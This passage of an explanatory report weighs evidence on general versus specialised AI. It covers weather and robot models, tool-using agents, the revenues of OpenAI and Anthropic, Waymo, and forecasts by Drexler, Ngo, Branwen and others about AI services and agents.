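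*ChaosNexus* (2025) has better evidence about which kinds of breadth help. Its developers trained a model on many artificial chaotic systems, in which a tiny change at the start can make a large difference later. The model then forecast weather records it had never seen, and did so better than models fine-tuned on up to 473,000 samples of that weather. Models trained on general time series did worse than those trained on chaotic systems, despite seeing much more data. The gain therefore came from practice on related problems, and variety alone was no substitute. The test used a benchmark of individual weather variables, so it does not show that ChaosNexus could compete with a global forecasting system.

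*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* warns that broad training does not guarantee realistic physics or good forecasts of extreme events, and that it may only carry errors from one task to another. A model that forecasts average days slightly better could still be a poor choice for flood warnings.

### Robots trained on many tasks

In robotics, a "policy" is a trained program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. For years each laboratory trained policies for its own robot. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project combined over a million recordings from 22 types of robot to test whether data from one robot would help train another. The team ran about 3,600 trials on six robots.

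For laboratories with little data of their own, a small policy trained on the combined data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had developed. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, the same policy did worse than one trained only on the local robot. A much larger version, with 55 billion weights, mostly removed this disadvantage. This fits the idea that tasks compete for capacity in a small network, so negative transfer can shrink as the network grows.

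In a closer comparison in 2025, the Toyota Research Institute trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of robot data covering many tasks and tested it against policies of the same design trained on one task each. The institute ran 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation, and the people running the real trials did not know which policy they were testing. After fine-tuning on a task, the broadly trained policy usually beat the single-task one, and it needed only a third to a fifth as much data to perform as well. Without fine-tuning, the results were mixed, so broad training did not remove the need to specialise.

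Homes are harder for robots than laboratories because every kitchen is different. Also in 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested its policy π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed. The company varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100, the policy did roughly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home, so general experience had nearly replaced specific practice. It still made mistakes that a person would not.

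General-purpose policies have struggled with wholly new tasks. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained policies on 300 simulated kitchen tasks, then tested them on longer tasks that they had not practised. The best policy, GR00T N1.5, succeeded 4.4% of the time, and π0.5 only 1.2%. This does not show that single-task policies are better, since they would have had no training for these tasks either. But the results give little support to Hawkins's hope that general machines will improvise. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated test, policies often began a task correctly but failed near the end, and they did worse on longer tasks.

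Simulations can misrepresent friction or lighting, and trials on real robots are slow. *RoboArena* (2025) compared general policies head to head on real robots and found that they coped well with different lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, but were far from reliable. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) explains that a few successes prove little because results can depend on table height, the wording of the instruction, object positions and many other factors. Six such factors with five settings each give 15,625 combinations. The researchers ran over 700 real trials on each of three tasks and found that choosing the most informative conditions to test worked better than picking them at random.

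Companies that need reliable robots have gone back to training them on specific tasks. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described a version of its general robot-control model that had learned from its own attempts at tasks such as making espresso and folding boxes. This training roughly doubled the amount of work the robot finished in an hour on the hardest tasks. The result was a specialised system built on a general model, as the latest translation models are.

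### General models that call specialists

A general model can delegate specialised work to other programs. In one common arrangement, an LLM interprets a request, chooses a specialist program, sends it the input and uses the result. A chatbot that can run Stockfish will play as well as Stockfish if it passes on the position correctly. The customer is using a general product, but a specialist program chooses the moves.

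The Virtual Lab, which researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub published in 2025, is a well-documented scientific example. The researchers wanted nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, that would attach to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. They gave the goal to several copies of GPT-4o with different roles, such as immunologist and critic. The copies discussed the problem, decided to modify four existing nanobodies, and wrote the code to connect three specialist programs:

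1. ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, rated possible mutations.
2. A version of AlphaFold predicted how each promising mutant would fit against the virus's spike protein.
3. Rosetta, a program based on physics, estimated how strongly the two would bind.

The best candidates went through the process again to add more mutations. The researchers then made 92 of the designs in a laboratory. Two bound to a recent variant better than the originals did and still bound strongly to the first strain of the virus.

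GPT-4o chose the tools and wrote the code to connect them, work the researchers would otherwise have done themselves. It is unclear whether it got better results than human researchers would have, because no human team attempted the same project. GPT-4o did not displace AlphaFold but increased its use. AlphaFold had not entirely displaced Rosetta either. Learned models had become much better at predicting a protein's shape, but the project still used Rosetta to estimate binding strength.

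This division of labour resembles the one between a CPU and a GPU, and the connection between the two parts is again a weakness. Stockfish returns a move and a number, so a chatbot cannot easily tell why the move is good. QUEEN avoids this by connecting Leela's internal layers directly to the language model. When Bhaskar and colleagues gave an early version of QUEEN a written list of the pieces instead of access to Leela, its rating fell from 1782 to about 514, and it lost every game. But the finished QUEEN is still weaker than Leela alone, so some of the expertise is lost in the transfer.

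Robots combine general and specialist networks partly because large models are slow. In Helix, which the robot maker Figure introduced in 2025, a model with 7 billion weights interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second. A smaller network, with 80 million weights, turns the large model's output into movements 200 times a second. Figure trained the two networks together, so the small one is more like a specialised component than an independent tool.

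### Formats, exact scores and speed limits

The domains where specialised systems lead tend to involve data that do not fit naturally into text. AlphaFold works with positions in space, and a weather model updates a grid that covers the Earth. Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble even with chess notation, because their language model split the names of squares inconsistently. They had to add a dedicated symbol for each of the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece.

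Answers in these domains can also be scored exactly. A game has a result, and predicted protein structures and temperatures can be compared with measured ones. Developers can therefore train a specialist on millions of examples without asking people to judge its answers. Time limits give specialists a further advantage. Stockfish has to examine millions of positions a second, and a weather forecast has to be ready before the weather it predicts.

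An exact score alone does not protect specialists. Programming contests have exact scores, but general models still overtook the specialised o1-ioi. Their developers have strong commercial reasons to train them on code, which is already text. Robotics has unusual data and strict speed requirements, but a tidy kitchen has no exact score, and recordings of any one task are scarce. Specialists seem safest where they have both a clear target and plenty of their own data, because general training has less to add.

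Chess ratings also suggest that part of the gap depends on what developers choose to train for. On chessbenchllm, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is rated 1643, while GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is rated 378 on its high setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, released three months later, is rated 1587. General ability is unlikely to have fallen and risen so sharply, so the amount of chess in the training data may explain much of the difference. A company could probably close more of the gap, but it has little reason to spend money on this when its chatbot can run Stockfish for free.

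## What developers build and customers use

Hawkins's argument from cost is about money as well as performance. If his feedback cycle operates in AI, the accounts of companies that sell general models should show that use brings in revenue, revenue pays for research, and better models attract more use.

### Revenue

Sherwood News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. An annualised figure projects recent sales over a full year. OpenAI calculates its figure by adding active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

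In September 2026 several news organisations put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected this to $50 billion. The difference comes from how sales through cloud companies are counted. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Someone had arrived at the $70 billion by recalculating OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, so that investors could compare the two companies.

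Revenue already earned is a firmer measure than a projection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports, citing an unnamed person, that OpenAI's revenue for July to September 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public in November. The table combines Anthropic's accounts, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, with third-quarter figures for both companies from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The last column, calculated for this report, divides revenue by total operating costs.

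| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion | 7% |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% |
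| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | 48% |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Of this, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, because notes that investors could exchange for shares had become more valuable (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The operating loss is a better guide to whether customers' payments cover the costs of the business.

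### Who pays for the next model

Investors paid for most of Anthropic's work until 2026, but customers now cover nearly all of it. Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, only $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. After the costs of serving customers, paying resellers and marketing, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with 2 cents a year earlier. This is good evidence for the link between revenue and investment, at least at one company over a few quarters.

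The improvement may not last. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and in 2026 demand grew so fast that the company ran short. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because its chips were so heavily used. The company warns that its margins could shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has agreed to buy about $800 billion of computing, and that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. In October 2026 its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* says demand for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, may be close to saturation,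 in which case Anthropic might struggle to pay.

OpenAI depends on investors much more. Its costs were about twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so investors paid for about half of its work in the hope of future customers. It has committed to buying around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

Some of these investors are also suppliers. Amazon and Google each own over $100 billion of Anthropic. In November, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the chip maker AMD and others agreed to invest $26 billion at the price Anthropic set for its public share sale. That sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic buys chips or computing from the four named companies, so some of their investment will come back to them as sales. A supplier could therefore keep the cycle going for a while with little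 money from the people who use the models.

The cloud companies' own construction spending is even harder to interpret. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital expenditure of $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025. Amazon initially planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026. AI is the main reason for the increase, but the data centres also run search engines, online shops and specialist models. The totals show that these companies expect demand for computing, but not how much of it will come from general models.

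### Whether better models attract more use

OpenAI's revenue growth recovered in the third quarter of 2026, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links to demand for its newer models and business products. Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to model quality, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

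Along with the change in quality, OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively, and Astra came out only in September, the last month of the quarter. Anthropic still added more revenue in dollars than OpenAI, about $5.3 billion compared with $3.3 billion. Customers who leave Claude for Astra are moving from one general model to another, which adds nothing to the feedback cycle for general models as a group.

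The next model, GPT-6.2, did not have the same effect. It finished every game in ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast and about the same as a Reuters source had given for September. People familiar with OpenAI blamed the model's lacklustre reception, but that can explain only part of the two-month standstill, because GPT-6.2 was not released until November. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters could not verify the November figure. If the figures are right, a higher score on a test of flexibility did not persuade customers to spend more.

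These sales are also weak evidence of what customers stopped buying. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Employees previously did most of that work, probably with ordinary software. Revenue from general models can therefore grow very quickly without taking sales from specialist AI.

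### Specialised versions of general models

Companies that sell general models also sell specialised products. Claude Code, to which Mint attributes most of Anthropic's growth, is a programming harness that runs on a general model. OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT Work for investment banking and equity research. In October 2026 it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, at half the price of two of its other models, for high-volume work such as processing invoices. A small specialised model should have the best chance of repaying its cost on repetitive work like this.

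OpenAI has twice developed a separate line of programming models and then merged it into the general one. The original Codex, released in 2021, was a version of GPT-3 trained further on code, and it powered GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew Codex and directed developers to its general models. It started a second line with GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. The last of that line, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in February 2026 and already went beyond programming, since OpenAI said it combined the programming ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. A month later OpenAI presented GPT-5.4 as its first mainline model to include GPT-5.3-Codex's programming abilities, though it kept Codex as a product name.

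In this case, specialising helped the general model. OpenAI could develop training methods for one valuable market and add the results to the model that every customer uses. A programmer who paid for GPT-5.3-Codex helped pay for a later model that lawyers and accountants could use too. This works only if OpenAI can keep negative transfer small.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, developers are releasing specialised versions of their general models. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and was available only to vetted users. Google released a cyber version of its general model Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, and OpenAI is now preparing models customised for cybersecurity and other new markets. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so a developer can make the general version refuse such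 requests and offer a more permissive version to customers it has checked. Google probably released its cyber version for a similar reason, at least in part. Such a specialised version could survive indefinitely, even if the general model had all the same skills, because its purpose is to control access.

### Model repositories

Specialised models are far more common on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. In 2025, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models on the site and used the publishers' labels to trace which ones were made by modifying earlier models. Modified models tended to support fewer languages than the originals, often only English. Alibaba claimed in April 2025 that developers had made over 100,000 models from its Qwen family.

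Most of these models have few or no users. When Osborne, Ding and Kirk studied about 348,000 models on the site in 2024, they found that over 70% had no downloads and that 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. People can fine-tune a model in an afternoon and publish it without expecting anyone to use it, so the number of specialised models is a very poor measure of demand for them.

Loïck Bourdois analysed the 50 publishers with the most downloads in October 2025 and found that over 90% of those downloads were of models with fewer than a billion weights. Many models this small do one narrow job, such as turning sentences into lists of numbers so that a search program can find similar ones. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from 2020 to 2025 and found that the average downloaded model had become 17 times larger. Both findings can be true because a few very large models can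 raise the average a great deal.

But download counts do not measure how much a model is used. An automatic test might download the same small model every day, while a company can download a large one once and serve a million people with it. Nobody can download Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT, so their use does not appear in these figures. The Hugging Face figures show that small specialised models are common components of other software, but not whether they are used more than general models.

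The family trees show that general and specialised models often depend on each other. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress other people's base models or adapt them to particular uses. Both the shared base and the specialised models built on it spread, although the owner of an open-weight base may earn nothing from this.

### What firms choose

Official statistics usually count firms that use AI of any kind. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Its definition includes image recognition and other specialised uses, so general models may not account for all of the increase.

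In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build AI agents and examined 20 projects in depth. In 70% of those projects, the team gave instructions to an existing model without changing its weights. This suggests that firms usually build agents without fine-tuning. However, the sample leaves out firms that solve the same problem without an LLM, and 20 projects are too few for a precise estimate.

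Many large companies use Anthropic's products, but often on a small scale. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 on Anthropic's products in the year to September 2026. For a company of that size, $100,000 is about the cost of one office employee. Anthropic's revenue comes from many fields, but its top five customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026.

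Large buyers also have the most to gain from specialising. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, originally relied on models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In March 2026 it released its own programming model, Composer 2, and then acknowledged that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An employee said that about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor has enough users to spread the cost of that training over a huge number of requests. Few firms have that many users, which probably explains why most of the teams that Pan and colleagues examined did not change their models' weights.

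### Waymo

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, runs one of the most widely used specialist AI systems. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its software only drives, and must react within a fraction of a second to data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

Waymo has nevertheless begun to use general models. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental system, based on Google's Gemini, that planned a car's path directly from camera images. They said that EMMA could process only a few images at a time, could not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computation. In December 2025 Waymo described a different arrangement, in which a fast component combines the sensor data and a slower one, a version of Gemini trained further on Waymo's driving data, interprets unusual scenes.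 If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the fast component may find that the lane is clear, while the slower one can recognise that the car should take another route. Waymo uses its large models to train smaller ones that can run in the car.

General models help with rare events in training too. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes of many kinds. The simulator can produce camera images and lidar readings of situations that Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado.

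This division of work supports part of Hawkins's argument from flexibility, since Waymo uses general models mainly for situations that its own driving records cover poorly. Waymo's dependence on Gemini is hard to measure because the company has not published how much worse its cars would drive without it. Waymo carried passengers for years before it described this arrangement, so a useful service did not require a general base. A general base may matter more as the company expands to cities with unfamiliar roads and weather.

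### What market share leaves out

A product's share of use depends on much more than how well it works. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, and OpenAI can offer it free to the others because investors cover the losses. A small company that sells specialist translation software cannot afford to do the same. A person who uses ChatGPT to translate a letter may therefore be choosing it because it is free, even though a paid service would translate the letter better.

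Bundling has a similar effect. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its consumer Office subscriptions and raised the price. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued it, alleging that it had not told some 2.7 million customers that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Those customers count as paying for a general model whether or not they wanted one. Business buyers often have a convenient default too. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where a firm can add Claude to an existing account without approving a new supplier.

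Switching costs keep customers with the systems they already use. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a piece of investor research, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but argues that switching costs do not fade in this way. The figures are an analyst's judgement, but computer customers faced a similar barrier in the cost of rewriting software for a new chip. Switching costs also protect the makers of specialised systems, since a hospital that has connected a radiology program to its records may keep it long after a better general model appears.

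Regulation can limit which systems customers are able to choose. Waymo needs permission to carry passengers without a driver, so its number of rides depends on where the authorities allow it to operate, as well as on how many cars it has and how well they drive. A general model that drove equally well would have no share of the market until it had the same permission.

However, a customer who pays for a general model only because it came with the office software still contributes to the feedback cycle by helping to fund the next version. An early lead in distribution can therefore become a lead in quality, if the developer spends the money on better models and they improve at the work customers want done.

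## Forecasts of general and specialised AI

Hawkins expects universal machines to become dominant late in this century, so sales in 2026 are only weak evidence of whether he is right. Some other forecasters who have considered the same period doubt that very capable AI has to be a single general system.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has the most detailed alternative. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expects AI to become able to do almost anything through a growing collection of services. Each service performs one kind of task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part, with limited time and resources. No single system has to do everything, as long as some services can develop new ones. In the slides for a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that "comprehensive" serves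 the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

Drexler argues that if AI can gradually take over every human task, including AI research, each advance would speed up the next. Many earlier writers imagined this happening inside one program that kept rewriting itself. Drexler thinks it would be easier for development systems to build and test separate products, as software companies already do. If a customer wanted something new, these systems would interpret the request, ask for clarification, train and test a service, and upgrade it while it was in use. The finished product, such as a translator or design program, would not need to be able to redesign itself.

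Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Services cover this space like tiles on a floor, and broader services have larger tiles. Software could describe every task and service with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and send each task to the service with the most similar vector. If all the vectors have length 1, the similarity of two vectors can be found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results.

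Suppose a request to translate a contract has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a translation service has (0.6, 0.8) and an image-labelling service has (0.8, −0.6). The request's similarity to the translation service is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and its similarity to the image-labelling service is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, so the request goes to the translation service. In practice, the vectors contain tens to thousands of numbers. Drexler cites a method that can search more than ten million of them in milliseconds, so a very large collection of services need not be slow to use.

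Some tasks would fall into gaps between the tiles. A slower system would then train a new service to fill the gap, and if that failed, a still broader research system would look for better network designs and training methods. Only the first customer with a given kind of task would have to wait. This addresses Hawkins's argument from flexibility, because a collection of dedicated systems could handle an unforeseen problem by adding another one. The approach works best where there is time to train a new service, which Hawkins's Mars robots might not have.

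Drexler's model also includes an answer to the argument from cost. A developer that receives data from a thousand driverless cars collects driving experience a thousand times as fast as it would from one, and it can spread the cost of training over all of them. Every car benefits, although none can do anything except drive. As with the GPU, the benefit depends on the number of users.

He thinks people will probably build a general agent, meaning a single system that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals, "unless actively prevented", because many researchers want to. But he sees little practical reason to build one, since customers pay for results, which the services could supply. He also thinks separate services would be safer, because developers could test each one and use some to check the work of others.

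### The services model in 2026

A language model that drafts a letter and then stops is a service in Drexler's sense, even if it can do many other things. Most AI products of 2026 are services by that standard. Their weights stay fixed while they work, and their developers train the next version separately. AI also helps to develop AI, much as Drexler expected. DeepMind generated most of AlphaProof's practice problems automatically, and Cohere used one model to correct the translations that another model learned from.

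Drexler was less accurate about how developers would build the services. He wrote that it would be surprising if one network design were best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. General models still do not match the best dedicated systems at board games, but a single model can describe a photograph, translate the description and write a program to store it. Drexler has since acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems would provide such services.

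Translation was one of his main examples. He expected that an AI translator would benefit from broad knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, and that its developers would optimise it for translation alone. The first prediction has held up well. The second fits Tencent's small translators, which beat a general model of similar size, but human judges at the 2025 translation contest usually preferred the best general model to every dedicated system.

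His report also argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because its developers would have to fit every ability into one system. Pretraining weakened this argument, because next-word prediction produced many abilities in the same network without anyone designing the connections between them.

### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing a critique, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He broadly agreed that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system with superhuman ability at nearly everything. But he thought a unified system would eventually be more competitive.

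One of his reasons is that many tasks do not divide neatly between services. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, drawing on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay. Engineers could train the parts together and let them develop their own ways of communicating, but then each part might no longer have a task that a person could name. Each service in Drexler's model must have such a task, because otherwise every lobe of the brain would count as a service.

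Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need similar abilities, it may be cheaper to build those abilities once, in a system that can pick up new tasks without retraining.

The systems of 2026 support this second objection more clearly than the first. General models use one set of weights for many kinds of work, and the best of them can learn an unfamiliar game from a few dozen moves without changing those weights. The evidence on dividing tasks is mixed. In the Virtual Lab, researchers and GPT-4o successfully split the design of nanobodies into steps for three specialist programs. Essays still seem better when one model writes the whole thing, but nobody has properly compared this with dividing the writing among several models.

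Ngo also argued that combining narrow services for a new task takes a broad understanding of the world. In the Virtual Lab, a general model did the combining. Drexler's report includes services that coordinate other services, and Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the coordinator from narrower parts too. Developers usually make a general language model the coordinator instead. The specialised systems stay in use, but the general model becomes the part that every customer needs.

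### Branwen's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen distinguishes tools from agents. A tool gives a person information, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, while an agent acts on the information, as a driverless car does. The essay's reading list describes Drexler's report as arguing that narrow tools will win economically, but the essay was not written as a reply to it.

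Branwen's economic argument is that people slow decisions down. If a person's checks take half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. As the program improves, the person also has less to contribute. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, human players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

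He also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a program can find the lowest passing mark on an exam scored from 0 to 100 in about seven steps if it always checks the middle of the remaining range, but it may need a hundred or so if it has to rely on randomly chosen candidates. AlphaGo gained in a similar way when it moved from copying human games to playing its own, because it could then explore positions that people had never reached.

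Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only give advice. This assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when it should not act, a condition that is hard to meet if mistakes have serious consequences.

Products have moved towards agents, as Branwen expected. Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs tests instead of only suggesting code. But an agent need not be general. AlphaGo only plays Go, and a Waymo car makes its own decisions but only drives. Drexler's services can also include agents if their tasks are limited. Branwen's argument is therefore a good reason to expect AI that acts on its own, but a much weaker reason to expect one system to replace many.

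### Adoption over decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast how quickly people will put AI to use. They treat the invention of methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate stages, each with its own delays. A hospital has to find out whether a system is safe, and a company may have to rearrange its work before the system saves any money. They compare AI to electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and train their workers before electric motors paid off.

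Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than this comparison might suggest. The forecast could still be right, because companies can buy AI long before they reorganise around it. Slow adoption would delay the displacement of specialised systems by general models, but would not prevent it.

A general-purpose assistant that could handle anyone's email, travel and accounts straight away would be strong evidence that each field does not need slow product development. The products of 2026 come closer to this than those of 2024. Developers can often build an agent without fine-tuning, but they still have to write instructions and connect the model to other software. GPT-6.2 Astra's difficulty with spreadsheets suggests that many people could not yet leave such an assistant unsupervised.

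The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt argued in *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022) that AI systems were still built for single tasks and that artificial general intelligence was unlikely to arrive any time soon. ChatGPT came out later that year, and his description of existing systems was soon out of date. His forecast may still prove correct if "general" means as capable as a person in every area.

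### What forecasting questions ask

Forecast dates for general AI depend partly on whether the question requires a single system. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. The system has to pass a two-hour conversation test, assemble a complicated model car and do well on written questions and programming problems. It must also be unified, able, for example, to describe its progress while building the car. Specialised programs joined together for these tasks, as Drexler's services could be, would not count even if they passed every test.

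The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records ("superforecasters"), uses a test in which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The test measures what AI can do at work and puts less weight on how the AI's components fit together.

| Question | Median date | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
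| Metaculus: "weakly general" AI, with no physical task | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | 2050 | April to May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | 2047 | April to May 2026 |

The institute's dates, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), are conditional on general AI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Given that condition, the chance of arrival by 2050 is one half, so the overall chance is 40%. This figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

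The Metaculus and institute forecasts are at least 15 years apart, but the two groups contain different people and answered different questions, so the gap does not measure how much the difficulty of unifying a system matters. The occupational test is much harder in most respects, because AI would fail it by lagging behind in a single profession, although only the Metaculus question requires a robot.

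Neither question is about whether specialised systems will disappear. A general system could meet both definitions and still call Stockfish for chess moves. Specialised systems could also lose most of their customers in some fields, such as translation, long before any system met either definition. An early date for general AI makes it more likely that general models will soon be good enough for many jobs, but a small specialised system might still do the same jobs for less.

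### A forecast that starts with coding

The AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the best-known forecasts of rapid AI progress, relies heavily on evidence from programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, is doubling every four to four and a half months. Most of the tasks behind this trend involve software. At this rate, AI would take about 18 to 20 months to progress from eight-hour tasks (a working day) to 167-hour tasks (a working month).

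The group's first major milestone is an AI that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. Faster coding would speed up experiments, and AI would later choose the experiments too. This progress would produce systems that surpass experts in nearly all intellectual work. General ability comes near the end of this sequence, after a long period in which one skill matters most.

The weakest step in the argument is from coding to everything else. A program can check most code by running it, but choosing a promising experiment takes judgement, and the results may take weeks to arrive. Better AI researchers could also use their skills to build excellent specialised systems. Drexler starts from much the same premise, that AI will automate AI research, but expects it to produce a collection of services. Automated research could therefore arrive very soon without settling whether general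 or specialised systems will do most of the work.

### Recommendations for specialised AI

Several writers argue that developers should build specialised systems, which is a different claim from predicting that they will. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made the case for specialised AI in *The New York Times* in 2025. *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) asks researchers to choose specific goals, try more varied approaches and involve more people in deciding what to build. The 2026 paper by Goldfeder and colleagues recommends specialisation and also claims that specialised systems will perform better.

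Such advice is weak evidence about the future. If companies were already turning away from general models, there would be little need to urge them to do so. Companies also have a reason to ignore the advice, since a general model lets them sell to every industry at once. The advice could still affect public funding or regulation, which could change what is profitable.

Drexler described his model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". Its forecast could be wrong even if its recommendation is right, since developers might build a unified agent although services would have been safer. Services might also prevail for commercial reasons and turn out to be dangerous. Ngo considered the model more valuable as a research agenda than as a prediction, because it drew attention to ways of building capable AI from limited parts.

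### Hawkins's prediction so far

Hawkins's main prediction will be hard to judge even at the end of the century. He predicted that most intelligent machines would be universal, but he also regards flexibility as part of intelligence. A car-painting robot is unintelligent by his definition, so a world with a billion such robots and a million universal machines would still fit the prediction. A real test would have to count every system that does work people now call AI. The result would then depend on whether one counted the models or the money customers spend on them. Small specialised models are probably far more numerous than general ones.

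Since 2021, AI has moved in the direction he predicted. General models have gone from continuing short paragraphs to doing paid work in many fields, and they have overtaken some specialised systems. This progress has been faster than he expected, and his forecast allowed for several more decades.

His view of the technology has held up much less well. He can still say that deep learning has not produced human-like general intelligence, because today's models do not keep learning after training. But he presented a brain-based design as the way to build general machines, and deep learning produced much more general models without one. His own project has released nothing with a comparable range of abilities.

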